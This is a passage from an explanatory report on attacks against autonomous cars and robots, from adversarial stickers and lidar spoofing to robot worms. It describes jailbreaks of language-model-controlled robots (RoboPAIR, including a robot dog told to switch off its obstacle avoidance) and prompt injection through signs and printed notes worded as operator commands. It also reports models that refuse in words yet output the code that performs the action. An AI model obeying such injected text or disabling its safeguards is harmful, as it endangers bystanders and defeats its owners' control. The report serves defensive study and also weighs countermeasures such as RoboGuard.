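The expression in brackets is the attacker's problem described earlier, and the average is over all the training pictures. Training takes several times as long as usual because the program has to construct an attack before each step of learning. The model also tends to become somewhat less accurate on ordinary pictures, which matters because a car sees far more ordinary signs than altered ones.

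Adversarial training makes attacks harder, but it doesn't guarantee that the model will resist changes the program didn't find. It also prepares the model mainly for the kinds of change its engineers included. A model trained on faint changes across the whole picture may still misread a sign with a bright sticker on it, and an attacker who knows how the engineers trained it can look for kinds of change they left out.

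### A guarantee with a short reach

Randomized smoothing gives a mathematical guarantee. The software adds random noise to a picture many times, classifies each noisy copy, and chooses the most frequent answer. A small change to the original picture shifts the whole collection of noisy copies only slightly, so it can't change the vote by much. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved exactly how large a change the vote can withstand when the noise follows a bell curve. The answer stays the same for every change whose ℓ2 size is below

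R = (σ / 2) × (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)).

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, p₁ the share of noisy copies that receive the winning label, and p₂ the share for the runner-up. The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. For noise of 0.5, a winning share of 0.99 and 0.01 for the runner-up, the two values are 2.326 and −2.326, so

R = 0.25 × 4.652 ≈ 1.16.

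A sticker that changes 1,000 pixels by 0.5 in all three colour channels makes a change of size √(1,000 × 3 × 0.5²), or about 27, which is more than twenty times the radius. The guarantee covers a change of that strength to one pixel (size 0.87) but not to two (size 1.22). An attacker who spread a change of size 1.16 evenly over a picture 224 pixels square would move each value by only 0.003, less than one of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary digital image.

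The sticker may still fail to fool the classifier, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that it will fail. More noise would enlarge the radius, but with the same voting shares, a radius of 27 would require noise of almost 12 on a scale where black and white are 1 apart. No classifier could recognise anything under that much noise.

Cohen and colleagues tested the method on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. For 49 per cent of the pictures, their classifier gave the right answer and was guaranteed to keep giving it under any change smaller than 0.5. This was progress, since they knew of no other certified defence that was feasible on such pictures, but a car could not rely on it. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes later efforts to enlarge the radius, some of which combine smoothing with adversarial training, and to certify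 regions of other shapes. It also mentions several negative results about what smoothing can achieve.

Speed is a further obstacle, because the software can only estimate the voting shares from a sample of noisy copies. To be 99.9 per cent sure that the true winning share is at least 0.99, it needs the same answer on all 688 copies in a sample. With a camera that takes 20 pictures a second, the software would have to make almost 14,000 classifications a second for a single sign.

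The guarantee also covers only whether the classifier's answer stays the same, not whether it is correct. If a sticker has already led the classifier to a wrong answer, smoothing can certify that small further changes won't correct it. *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) measures an attack's strength by the size of the region around the altered picture in which the smoothed classifier provably keeps giving the same wrong answer.

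### Do more sensors help?

Combining cameras, radar and lidar should force an attacker to deceive several devices at once, because a sticker on a sign doesn't affect a lidar's distance measurements and a laser aimed at a lidar doesn't necessarily disturb the radar. Sato and colleagues agree that mixing sensors generally makes a car more robust, but they consider it "far from being sufficient as a defense".

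Sato and colleagues give several reasons why additional sensors may not protect a car from an attack on its lidar. Driverless cars rely heavily on lidar, so the other sensors may not be able to overrule it. A second lidar may add little, because manufacturers avoid overlapping scans that would interfere with each other, which leaves many areas covered by a single sensor. Researchers have also found ways to attack cameras, radar and ultrasonic sensors, and a 2021 paper that Sato and colleagues cite describes physical attacks that make an object invisible to camera and lidar together. *SoK* (2025), a review of sensor attacks on autonomous vehicles, traces how such an attack spreads through the car's software. If the software relies mostly on lidar when it combines sensor data, an object that the lidar misses is also missing from the combined picture. The car can then hit the object if it is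 close and the attack continues without a break.

These are arguments about design more than measurements. The collision with the inflatable car shows little about vehicles that combine sensors, because Sato and colleagues describe a vehicle that looked for obstacles with its lidar and mention no cross-check by camera or radar. A more convincing test would be an attack at road speed on a vehicle that can use one sensor's data to reject another's.

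The effect of these attacks depends heavily on how the car resolves disagreements between its sensors. Suppose an attacker has blinded the lidar, and the camera and radar each detect a pedestrian 90 per cent of the time, independently (the numbers are invented). If the car brakes whenever any sensor reports an obstacle, it misses the pedestrian 1 per cent of the time. If it brakes only when two sensors agree, it misses the pedestrian 19 per cent of the time. But the first rule also lets an attacker stop the car by faking a wall in the lidar data alone, which would have no effect under the second. Designers therefore have to choose which attack to make easier. Since a needless stop is usually less harmful than hitting someone, they have reason to favour the first rule at low speed. On a motorway the choice is much less clear, because hard braking can cause a rear-end collision.

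Sensors can also help a car recognise an attack. Sato and colleagues note that their method of hiding objects leaves a distinctive random pattern in the point cloud, which software should be able to detect. They recommend that the car then slow down, as people do when they can't see well, though they call the right response an open problem that depends heavily on the situation. An attacker could still use a laser to hold up traffic, but pedestrians would be safer than if the car drove on at full speed.

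## Robots that take orders from language models

Stickers and false laser echoes make a machine misperceive its surroundings, but a robot run by a language model can read a sign correctly and still do the wrong thing, because it may treat the words as an order. These robots are convenient because their owners can give them tasks in ordinary language, but strangers can sometimes do the same.

### From words to movement

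Engineers often use a language model as a robot's planner. The model receives the owner's command, a description of the surroundings and a list of functions the robot can perform, such as walking a given distance or taking a picture. It writes a sequence of these functions, and ordinary control software turns each one into motor movements. A vision-language model can also receive camera images.

A vision-language-action model takes a picture and a command and directly outputs the next small movement, such as how far to shift and turn the gripper, without needing a list of functions. It then repeats the process with a new picture. Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, see a sizeable gap between what such models can do and what consumer products require.

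Both kinds of model mix the owner's words with whatever the camera sees. Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, write the calculation in a vision-language model as

y = f_l(f_v(I), f_t(p)).

Here I is the picture and p is the text of the command. The function f_v turns the picture into lists of numbers, f_t does the same for the text, and the language model f_l combines them to write the output y. Both sets of numbers share one mathematical space, which lets the model connect the word "cup" with the cup in the picture. But f_v also puts any instruction written on the cup into that space, with no reliable mark of who wrote it. Training can teach the model to give the owner's words more weight, but an attacker may find wording that overcomes this learned tendency.

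Even a dependable mark would not be enough, because robots have to obey some strangers. Chang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!*, give the example of a sign that reads "turn right". It might guide a car around a roadblock, point to a car park the passenger doesn't want, or lure the car off a cliff, so neither following every sign nor ignoring them all is safe. They tested seven models and found that the models often made little use of signs when planning. The models with better spatial perception followed misleading signs more readily than helpful ones.

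### RoboPAIR

The best-known early experiments assumed that the attacker could give the robot orders. *Jailbreaking LLM-Controlled Robots* (Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues, 2024) studied jailbreaks, which are requests worded so that a model does something it was trained to refuse. The paper's program, RoboPAIR, automates the search for such wording. One language model generates a request, and the robot's model responds. Two more models score the response, one for how fully it complies and the other for whether the robot could carry it out. The first model then uses the scores to try again, up to ten times. PAIR, an older program for chatbots, didn't check whether the robot could carry out the response, and it often produced stories or commands for functions the robot didn't have.

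The team attacked three systems. The first was Dolphins, a self-driving language model from Nvidia that is open to anyone, so the team had full access to it. They showed it seven short traffic videos and asked for plans for acts such as hitting pedestrians or driving off a bridge. The second was the Jackal, a wheeled robot from Clearpath Robotics with a planner based on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The team knew the planner's instructions and design but could not alter the control software beneath it. The third was the Go2, a commercial robot dog from Unitree, which they could reach only by voice command. The seven tasks for the Jackal and the Go2 included colliding with a person, blocking an emergency exit and spying on people. The team tried each method five times on each task.

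| Successful attempts out of 35 | Dolphins | Jackal | Go2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain request | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Repeated request with fewer details | 35 | 32 | 34 |
| PAIR | 9 | 5 | 17 |
| RoboPAIR | 35 | 35 | 35 |

Dolphins wrote plans that no car carried out. The Go2 physically performed the actions, and Robey and colleagues describe this as the first successful jailbreak of a commercial robot. They worked out the wording on a computer, then read it aloud to the robot. Attacks on the Jackal and the Go2 required physical access, and the team did not think the technology posed a catastrophic risk yet. Newer models have replaced GPT-4o and the GPT-3.5 model that the Go2 apparently used, so these rates describe the robots of 2024.

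### The same command can be safe or dangerous

All three systems refused most plain requests. When the team asked again without the details that made the purpose obvious, the systems nearly always complied. The same command to walk forward is harmless in an empty corridor but dangerous if someone is standing in the way.

Refusal training works better for chatbots than for robots. Instructions for building a bomb are harmful in any setting, but whether a robot's action is harmful depends on what the robot is carrying and who is nearby. Learning to reject violent language does not teach a model to check either. Robey and colleagues conclude that these robots are unsafe even without an attacker. For example, a well-meaning owner may send a robot through a doorway without knowing that a child is behind the door.

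A language model's refusal may not stop the robot from acting. *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (2026), a survey of attacks on these robots, describes models that decline a command in words but still output the code that carries it out.

### Signs that give orders

An attacker can use prompt injection without being the robot's user. In CHAI, an attack by Burbano and colleagues, the attacker can only show the robot a sign. A program first looks for short phrases that produce the response the attacker wants, then for the most effective colours. It tests each candidate on many pictures of a scene, so that the sign will also work from new viewpoints. The table shows how often, without and with the sign, two models gave the attacker's chosen answer, which in most cases was dangerous. The first three rows use pictures that the program had not seen during its search.

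| Test | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, sign |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Drone chooses a roof to land on (simulated) | 0% | 71.4% | 21.9% | 52.2% |
| Drone looks for a police car (simulated) | 0% | 91.0% | 15.0% | 66.5% |
| Car chooses its next action (recorded street scenes) | 2.1% | 81.9% | 33.1% | 51.3% |
| Small robot car, sign on the obstacle (hardware) | 4.3% | 87.8% | 17.4% | 54.3% |
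| Small robot car, sign beside the obstacle (hardware) | 4.3% | 92.5% | 17.4% | 42.1% |

The signs had a smaller effect on InternVL, an openly available model, than the attack's success rates imply. On the street scenes, InternVL gave the attacker's answer a third of the time with no sign present, and adding the sign raised that rate by only 18 percentage points. For GPT-4o, the sign accounted for nearly all of the errors. In the hardware test, another robot blocked the way and the correct decision was to stop. In one explanation, GPT-4o wrote that driving on could cause a collision but recommended it anyway because the sign suggested it was safe.

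The hardware figures count decisions on photographs from the robot car's camera, not collisions. Burbano and colleagues did let the model control a complete flight in a simulator, where the sign diverted the drone to a debris-covered roof in 92 per cent of runs. Without the sign, the drone always chose the clear roof. The researchers did not attack a commercial vehicle, and most of the older sticker attacks failed when Wang and colleagues tried them on production cars. A driverless taxi may also have a separate collision-avoidance system that does not read signs.

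Wording composed by a person can be enough to mislead a model that directs a robot. In *Hijacking Robots with a Piece of Paper*, Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026) placed printed notes on a table in front of a robot arm. They showed three models photographs of this workspace and asked which basket a piece of fruit should go in, but the arm never moved. In 1,800 attack trials per model, the notes led to the wrong basket 27.0 per cent of the time with GPT-4o, 29.4 per cent with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.0 per cent with Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-32B. Notes with a harmless greeting never caused this error.

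Notes that looked like ordinary labels never worked. Those worded as if they came from an operator, a control system or a safety procedure succeeded in 57 to 80 per cent of trials on GPT-4o and Gemini, depending on the owner's command. Gemini was more vulnerable when the command stated the sorting rule, apparently because the note could then replace that rule. The model's explanation mentioned the note in nearly all of the 1,105 successful attacks, so the model had generally noticed the text and given it priority.

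Samarakoon and colleagues say Qwen's rate was low because it overlooked the notes, and warn that a more conspicuous note might work better. Their data only partly support this explanation, since Qwen explicitly rejected the note in 20 per cent of the failed attacks. Putting fruit in the wrong basket is also harmless, so the experiment does not show how often the models would follow a dangerous note.

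### One sign, several robots

When a single planner controls several robots, text that one robot sees can affect the others. In *When Prompts Control Robots*, Nagaraja, Bagari and Bahsi (2026) tested this in a simulated kitchen with GPT-4o-mini. They added false notices directly to the robots' observations, which assumes that a camera would have read them perfectly. The second robot carried out harmful actions in all five runs when only the first robot's observations contained the notice, but the first robot never did when only the second's contained it.

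Nagaraja and colleagues attribute this to the order of the text, saying that the model chooses the first robot's action before it reaches the second robot's observations. That is doubtful, because a language model receives the whole prompt before it writes its answer. The difference between the two conditions is clear even with five runs each, but its cause is uncertain.

Such an attack can be hard to notice. In 13 of the 30 attacked runs with more than one robot, the robots completed both the attacker's task and the owner's. A supervisor who checked only whether the food had reached the fridge would have seen nothing wrong. Longer attacks were less reliable. On average, a single robot completed 63 per cent of the steps when the notice gave instructions for two breakages, and 15 per cent when it gave instructions for a four-step sequence ending with a knife in a microwave.

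Attackers can also use sound, as hackers in Shanghai demonstrated by taking over a humanoid robot with spoken commands.

### Attacks on models that output movements

Vision-language-action models are vulnerable to jailbreaks too. Samarakoon and colleagues cite work from 2025 that adapted chatbot attacks to gain complete control over robots that use these models. The models are also vulnerable to adversarial examples, such as a wordless printed pattern that can trigger a movement the attacker has chosen.

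*Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) describes such a pattern for OpenVLA, an openly available model. On LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for robot arms, the attack succeeded every time when the attacker had full access to the model, and 79 to 86 per cent of the time without it. Even without an attack, the robot failed in 23.5 per cent of trials with no pattern and 39.5 per cent with a harmless one, so the attack without full access roughly doubled the failure rate seen with a harmless pattern.

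The hardware evidence comes from a Franka robot arm that was putting a slice of bread into a basket. When the printed pattern came into the camera's view, the arm moved to the attacker's chosen position and stayed there. It resumed its task when the pattern was gone, and stopped again when the pattern returned. This demonstration shows that the attack can work outside a simulator, but not how often it would, because it covered only one task.

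Attackers used to need a new pattern for each model or task. *Exploiting Vulnerabilities* (2026) claims the first physical attack that works across vision-language-action models of different designs, and reports that it works on real robots. If others confirm this, switching to a different model would be a weaker defence, because robots from different makers could share the same weakness.

### Checking the plan before the robot moves

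Since the danger depends on the robot's surroundings, a safeguard has to take them into account. RoboGuard, built by Ravichandran and colleagues, checks each plan against a map of the objects and people the robot has found. A separate language model receives the map and a few general rules, such as not harming anyone, but not the user's request. It turns the rules into specific restrictions, such as keeping the robot out of the area where a person is standing. A conventional program then checks the plan against these restrictions and replaces the plan if it violates any of them.

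In simulation, RoboGuard cut the success rate of RoboPAIR's requests from 92.3 to 2.3 per cent over 210 trials. Attackers who could see its internal workings raised the rate to 5.2 per cent. On a real Jackal robot, all 35 harmful requests succeeded without RoboGuard and none with it. RoboGuard blocked none of the safe tasks in either setting. The hardware result is encouraging, but the 35 requests were variations on only seven tasks.

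Ravichandran and colleagues prove that the final plan always obeys RoboGuard's restrictions, but they cannot prove that the restrictions are the right ones, because a language model writes them. This runtime monitor therefore has a part that is neither simple nor proven. Most of the failures arose in that part, for example when the model did not recognise that a hammer could be used as a weapon.

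RoboGuard also depends on an accurate map. In one test, the team ordered the robot to find a person and run into them. The map was empty at first, so RoboGuard let the robot explore, and it blocked the collision only after the robot detected somebody. If an attacker hid that person from the sensors, as Sato and colleagues did with a laser, nothing on the map would trigger RoboGuard to intervene.

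### Keeping the owner's words apart

Samarakoon and colleagues tried three simple ways to stop printed notes from overriding the owner's orders. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded under each.

| Defence | GPT-4o | Gemini | Qwen |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 27.0% | 29.4% | 5.0% |
| Instruction to ignore text in the picture | 6.7% | 0.3% | 0% |
| Second check of the plan against the command | 4.1% | 2.9% | 0% |
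| Covering all text before the model sees the picture | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Covering the text stopped every attack in 5,400 trials, but a robot that cannot read would be dangerous in a pharmacy. Covering text would probably not stop the wordless patterns that work on OpenVLA. An instruction to ignore text is easy to add, but it relies on the same model that the note is meant to influence. Even with that instruction, GPT-4o followed two of the notes every time when given one form of the owner's command.

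Nagaraja and colleagues separated the robots from one another by giving each its own call to the model. This reduced the harmful actions but did not end them, since the robots still shared a memory and a list of tasks.

Another approach lets some signs through. Chang and colleagues use several models to separate perception from decision-making and to judge whether a sign is reliable. They report that their system keeps more than 95 per cent of helpful signs and lets about 3 per cent of misleading ones succeed, whereas six existing defences rejected too many helpful signs. Of their main test cases, 250 were about editing pictures and 100 were about robots, so much of the evidence comes from a setting where mistakes don't injure anyone.

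A stricter approach is authentication, in which a robot accepts instructions only from people it can identify. Burbano and colleagues think this could work in a household but not on a public street, where a car has to respond to a road worker it has never encountered.

### Limits on force and speed

Robey and colleagues call for hard physical limits on what a robot can do. None of these studies measured how well limits on force or speed would work against an attack. But a slower robot has much less kinetic energy, so a speed limit would reduce the harm of a collision regardless of what the model had read or misunderstood. The limit would also work without an accurate map.

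Limiting a robot's speed and force would do little to prevent most of the other tasks in the RoboPAIR experiments. A slow, weak robot can still block an emergency exit or photograph people in secret. Tight limits also make a robot less useful, because one that cannot push hard enough to hurt somebody may be unable to open a heavy door.

The model must also be unable to remove the limits. The Go2 had an obstacle-avoidance system, but its language model could call a function that switched that system off. When Robey and colleagues told the robot to use that function and then walk forward, it walked into whatever was in its path.

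## Malware that can spread between humanoid robots: the Unitree findings

An intruder who has full control of a robot's computer can switch off its obstacle avoidance without manipulating a language model. Between September 2025 and August 2026, researchers showed three times that they could take such control of robots from Unitree, the Chinese maker of the Go2. Each time, they also claimed or demonstrated that one hijacked robot could infect another, which would make the malware a worm.

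### UniPwn: the same keys in every robot

Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed UniPwn, a set of flaws in Unitree robots, on 20 September 2025. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* calls UniPwn the first major public exploit of a commercial humanoid, as far as the magazine knows. The exploit worked on the four-legged Go2 and B2 and the humanoid G1 and H1. The weakness was in the Bluetooth connection that owners use to set up a robot's Wi-Fi, so the attacker had to be within Bluetooth range, typically tens of metres.

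Unitree had encrypted this connection with the same keys in every robot, and Makris had published those keys in July. Another flaw, in the software that handled the Wi-Fi settings, let an attacker run commands with full privileges. *CVE-2025-35027* (2025), an entry in the register of known flaws kept by INCIBE, Spain's cybersecurity agency, adds that all Unitree models use firmware (built-in software) derived from one codebase. A robot dog and a humanoid can therefore have the same flaw.

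The code that Makris and Finisterre published only rebooted a robot. They inferred that an infected robot could find others in range and take them over by itself. This is plausible because all of these robots have the radio an attacker needs, and the same keys work on all of them. However, TechRadar's *Calm down everyone* points out that actual spread would depend on how owners configure, update and operate their robots.

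A hacked robot could also attack targets other than robots. *Los robots humanoides usados por las fuerzas de seguridad pueden ser fácilmente* (Piacente, 2026) summarises an audit of the G1 led by Víctor Mayoral-Vilches, founder of the security company Alias Robotics. His team concluded that an AI hacking program installed on the robot could attack the computer network of the building it worked in. They also found that the robot sent status data to outside servers every five minutes without telling its operator.

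### A spoken command in Shanghai

Keeping a robot off the internet does not protect it from an attack over Bluetooth. Researchers from Darknavy, a security firm based in Singapore and Shanghai, demonstrated a similar weakness on stage at GEEKCon, a Shanghai hacking event, in late 2025. They took over an internet-connected robot just by speaking to it, apparently through prompt injection. According to OODA Loop's *Single voice command exposes humanoid robots to hijacking and cascading attacks*, that robot then used short-range wireless signals to infect another that was not connected to any network.

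Fanatical Futurist's *Cascading Chinese cyber attack uses a single voice command* (2025), a blog post, says that the second takeover took less than three minutes and that one hacked robot walked up to a mannequin and punched it to the ground. The post says the wireless link was NFC, the technology in contactless bank cards, which works over a few centimetres. If that is right, robots would almost have to touch to infect each other, and a worm would spread far more slowly than over Bluetooth. OODA Loop's wording could describe either NFC or Bluetooth.

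The demonstration showed one robot infecting one other under conditions the researchers had arranged, so a longer chain of infections is an inference. The takeover is better documented, because Darknavy's Qu Shipei repeated one for a journalist. Qiao (2025), in *Robots Can Be Hacked in Minutes, Chinese Cybersecurity Experts Warn*, describes how a Unitree humanoid stopped responding to its controller after about a minute and then rushed at the reporter, swinging its fist. Qu's colleague Xiao Xuangan explained that the attackers bypass the official remote control and drive the motors directly. An operator may therefore be unable to stop the robot with that remote.

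Darknavy found weaknesses in several components. Qu's abstract for a conference talk, *Skynet Starter Kit*, lists flaws in radios, cloud services and the AI agents on the robots, and mentions consumer models such as the G1 AIR. Lin Yipei, a robotics engineer whom Qiao interviewed, blames the industry's immaturity. Most of Unitree's four-legged robots went to researchers, teachers and consumers, often with remote login and low-level motor control left on to make debugging easier. Carmakers usually turn such functions off before selling a car.

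### UniBLEed: a key for anyone who asked

Security researcher Olivier Laflamme spent about three months studying the G1 and published his results on 27 August 2026 under the name UniBLEed. They concern the G1 EDU, which Unitree sells as a separate model. Xakep, a Russian computing magazine, reports that the flaws affect firmware versions 1.4.5 to 1.5.2 and that Laflamme reproduced them on four robots.

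By this time Unitree had apparently stopped relying on shared keys. Each G1 EDU had its own key, which an attacker within Bluetooth range could obtain only through Unitree's cloud service. But the service gave the key to anyone with a Unitree account, without checking that the robot belonged to that account, as The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) explains. With the key, Laflamme could exploit faulty Wi-Fi set-up software to gain full control of the computer that runs the motors, camera and speaker. He also found another way in from the local network, through the robot's chatbot service.

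Laflamme then tested the worm by having an infected G1 attack a second G1 in the same room. This is stronger evidence than Makris and Finisterre had offered, but it doesn't show how well the worm would spread among dozens of moving robots with different settings. VulnCheck's *Unitree G1 EDU 1.5.2 BLE GATT RCE via WiFi Provisioning Stack*, a security advisory, rates the flaw 7.7 out of 10 for severity but rates the attack's complexity as high, so many attempts might fail.

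*Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* (Paganini, 2026) quotes Laflamme's warning that an intruder could disable collision detection on a machine weighing about 90 pounds (41 kilograms). At a walking pace of 1.5 metres per second, such a robot has about 46 joules of kinetic energy, roughly one twenty-thousandth that of a two-tonne car at motorway speed. It can still injure someone by falling on them or hitting them with an arm. Qiao reports that an out-of-control robot injured a person's foot at one company, and that a four-legged robot ran into children at a Beijing trade show in August 2025, though nobody attributed either accident to hackers. Because each robot can do so little harm, the danger of a robot worm depends mostly on how many robots it reaches.

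### When a worm grows

A worm takes hold only if each infected robot infects more than one other on average. Epidemiologists apply the same rule to diseases and call this average R. For a worm that travels by short-range radio,

R = n × p,

where n is the number of vulnerable robots that come within range of an infected one before somebody stops it, and p is the chance of infecting each of them. One infected robot leads to R more, those lead to R², and so on. If R is below 1, each round is smaller than the one before, and the outbreak dies out after an average total of 1 / (1 − R) robots. If R is above 1, the rounds grow until the worm runs short of new victims.

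The table compares 200 robots in a warehouse with robots scattered across a city's homes, where most have no other robot in range. All the inputs are invented.

| | Warehouse | Homes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Vulnerable robots within range (n) | 20 | 0.4 |
| Chance of infecting each (p) | 25% | 25% |
| Robots infected by each infected robot (R) | 5 | 0.1 |
| Average total from one infected robot | about 199 of 200 | 1.1 |

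The warehouse total comes from a standard formula for epidemics, which assumes that the robots meet at random. If the worm takes hold, the share z of robots that it eventually infects satisfies

z = 1 − e^(−Rz),

and for R = 5 this gives 99.3 per cent.

The outbreak would also be quick. If each attempt takes three minutes, about the longest that the Shanghai infection can have taken, and a robot makes its 20 attempts one after another, a round lasts an hour. About 6 robots are then infected after one hour, 29 after two, 104 after three and 198 after five. The spread slows towards the end because most attempts reach robots that are already infected. A technician who switches everything off after two hours keeps the other 171 robots from being infected, but by the next morning almost every robot would be infected.

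In the homes, an attacker who infected 100 robots directly would end up with a total of only about 111 infected robots. If nobody noticed and the robots kept trying until every attempt succeeded, R would rise only to 0.4 and the total to 167, because the number of neighbours limits the spread. A university robotics laboratory or a block of student flats would have a higher R than the average home. A robot that its owner takes to a repair shop or a trade fair could carry the worm from one such cluster to another.

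Distance protects homes from attackers who have to be nearby, but not from those who can send commands over the internet. Modern Robotics' *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) describes a flaw in the cloud permissions of Shark's robot vacuum cleaners. A researcher who uses the name tokay0 found that a digital certificate taken from one vacuum could be used to send commands to others in the same region of Amazon's cloud, wherever they were. He tested this on two vacuums he had bought. Over 24 hours, he saw about 674,000 vacuums in one region give the kind of reply linked to the command feature, though he did not try to control them. The maker fixed the flaw in its cloud service by 20 July 2026, and owners did not have to install anything.

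### Unitree's fixes

Updating robots protects them from a worm much as vaccination protects people from a disease. If a company updates a share v of its robots, R falls to R × (1 − v), so the outbreak stops growing once v exceeds 1 − 1/R. For the warehouse, this threshold is 80 per cent. If the company updated only half of its robots, R would be 2.5, and the worm could still infect about 89 of the 100 robots without the update.

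Unitree was slow to respond to UniPwn. Makris and Finisterre first contacted the company in May 2025 and went public after it stopped answering in July. On 29 September it announced it had "completed the majority of the fixes" and would soon distribute them. Mayoral-Vilches advised owners to use an isolated Wi-Fi network and turn off Bluetooth in the meantime. He also told IEEE Spectrum, "You need to hack the robot to secure it for real", which suggests few ordinary owners could fully follow his advice.

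Unitree set up a security department in the second half of 2025, according to Qiao, and its response to Laflamme was much better. It fixed the cloud service in July 2026, about two months after his report, and paid him at least $5,000. Paganini writes that Laflamme considered the collaboration close to ideal.

The fix to Unitree's cloud service stopped an infected robot from fetching the next robot's key through an unrelated account. This protected every G1 EDU at once from the attack as Laflamme had demonstrated it, just as Sprint's network change had protected the Jeeps from long-range attack. Unitree could not fix UniPwn this way, because an attacker already had the keys and did not need Unitree's servers, so Unitree had to change the software on each robot.

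The correction did not remove the faults inside the G1 EDU. The Hacker News notes that an attacker could still use an account linked to the target robot, or a key obtained earlier. At the end of August, the site could not confirm which firmware version, if any, fixed the faults. Modern Robotics later reported that Unitree had released version 1.5.5.0 on 1 September. This version reportedly blocks the attack, but Laflamme had not checked it himself. The release date also doesn't show how many owners have installed the update.

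Attackers could also use updates to get in. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-1442*, a record in the American government's vulnerability database, an outsider could alter Unitree's firmware updates and the robots would still accept them as genuine. The problem appeared to affect all of the company's current models as of 26 February 2026. Makris had warned in 2025 that malware could secretly stop a robot from installing new firmware. If a worm did this, sending out corrected firmware would protect uninfected robots but wouldn't fix infected ones, which technicians might have to restore by hand.

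No one has yet reported any of this happening outside a demonstration. At the end of August 2026, Rescana's *Critical Active Exploitation Alert*, despite its title, found no sign that criminals or states were using the UniBLEed flaws.

### Other makers' robots

Unitree's flaws are well known partly because researchers concentrate on its robots. Mayoral-Vilches told IEEE Spectrum that they do so because the robots are available and affordable, and Paganini puts the price of a G1 at about $20,000. A more expensive robot may have no published flaws because fewer people have looked for them.

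On 2 December 2026, the Robotic Hacking Community, a group linked to the DEF CON hacker conference, launched a database of publicly disclosed flaws in robots, drones and the AI software behind them. VicOne, a security firm, helped to build it. Modern Robotics reports these figures from the group's first analysis, which uses data up to 16 November.

| Finding | Records | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
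| Attackable over a network or from nearby, without physical access | 897 of 1,134 | 79.1% |
| Robot flaws attackable over a network with no login or action by the user | 167 of 255 | 65.5% |
| Robot flaws with a confirmed fix | 127 of 255 | 49.8% |
| Robot flaws that could seriously affect physical safety | 81 of 255 | 31.8% |

The safety ratings are the group's own judgement, not a count of proven attacks. The figures cover only disclosed flaws, so they can't show what share of robots is vulnerable, and many of the 897 records concern drones or AI software. A flaw without a confirmed fix may have an unconfirmed one, as UniBLEed did in September. Still, the group found confirmed fixes for 90 per cent of the flaws in AI software, so poor record-keeping probably doesn't fully explain the low figure for robots.

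The Vision 60, a four-legged robot from Ghost Robotics that armed forces and security teams use, was still unrepaired in late 2026. Anyone on its internal Wi-Fi could steer it without logging in, and Spain's cybersecurity agency, INCIBE, had no solution to report. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-12991* (2026) describes a related flaw that lets an attacker on the local network disconnect the operator and prevent them from regaining control.

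Robots can remain vulnerable even when the manufacturer fixes a flaw promptly. Universal Robots, which makes robot arms that work alongside people, fixed a control-software flaw rated 9.8 out of 10 for severity. TechRadar's *Security of your network is essential to security of your robot* points out that customers aren't protected until they install the fix. The company says its products aren't designed to be directly accessible from the internet, but a hijacked computer on the same factory network could attack them.

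Generative AI may also be making such flaws cheaper to find. Mayoral-Vilches, Ayucar-Carbajo and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity AI*, argue that it now lets people without specialist knowledge find flaws in consumer robots, such as lawnmowers and window cleaners. IOActive (2026) explains that their program received only each product's name and access to the robot, with no documentation or earlier research. If this holds for humanoids, they would have less of the protection that the high cost of skilled labour has given cars. However, Alias Robotics built the program and so has an interest in the claim. Laflamme, one of the paper's authors, still needed about three months for the G1.

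An operator who discovers a worm may not know which robots carry it, and may have to switch off uninfected ones too. Recorded Future (2026), a security firm, therefore advises companies to plan how they would keep working if they had to take an entire fleet offline.

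## Whole fleets that stopped at once: San Francisco and Wuhan

A worm could force an operator to take a whole fleet offline, but driverless taxis have also stopped in large numbers without one. A blackout in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 led the cars of Waymo, Google's sister company, to request more help than Waymo's staff could give. In Wuhan, on 31 March 2026, about 100 taxis run by the Chinese internet company Baidu stopped in traffic, for reasons that Baidu has not published. Nobody has reported that either incident was an attack. Waymo's cars relied on a shared service that could not keep up, while Baidu's may have lost such a service entirely.

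### More requests than answers

The San Francisco blackout began with a fire at an electricity substation. Power went out at 130,000 homes and businesses, nearly a third of the utility's customers in the city, according to Fortune. Traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and take turns. In uncertain situations, the car contacts remote staff, who indicate the safest action but do not steer, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025).

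Waymo says in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day but sometimes asked staff for confirmation first. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution when it had fewer cars. During the blackout the requests arrived faster than staff could answer them, and cars stood waiting at junctions. Waymo suspended the service that evening and resumed it the next afternoon.

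Such a queue can grow quickly even when staff are only slightly too few. In an invented example, a company's assistants can answer ten requests a minute. If eight requests arrive each minute, cars wait only briefly, but if twelve arrive, the backlog grows by two cars a minute. After an hour, 120 cars are waiting, and the last one will wait 12 minutes. Each waiting car also holds up traffic, which can cause other cars to need help. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, suspects that poor management of the queue could have made the delays spiral. He also noticed that some of the robotaxis were blocking others.

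City politicians questioning Waymo at a hearing in March 2026 cited company data showing nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes (Frances Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). The county's transportation authority, SFCTA, describes these as more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis. But Waymo told The Voice of San Francisco that just over 800 of its cars had entered the blackout area, so some must have stopped more than once.

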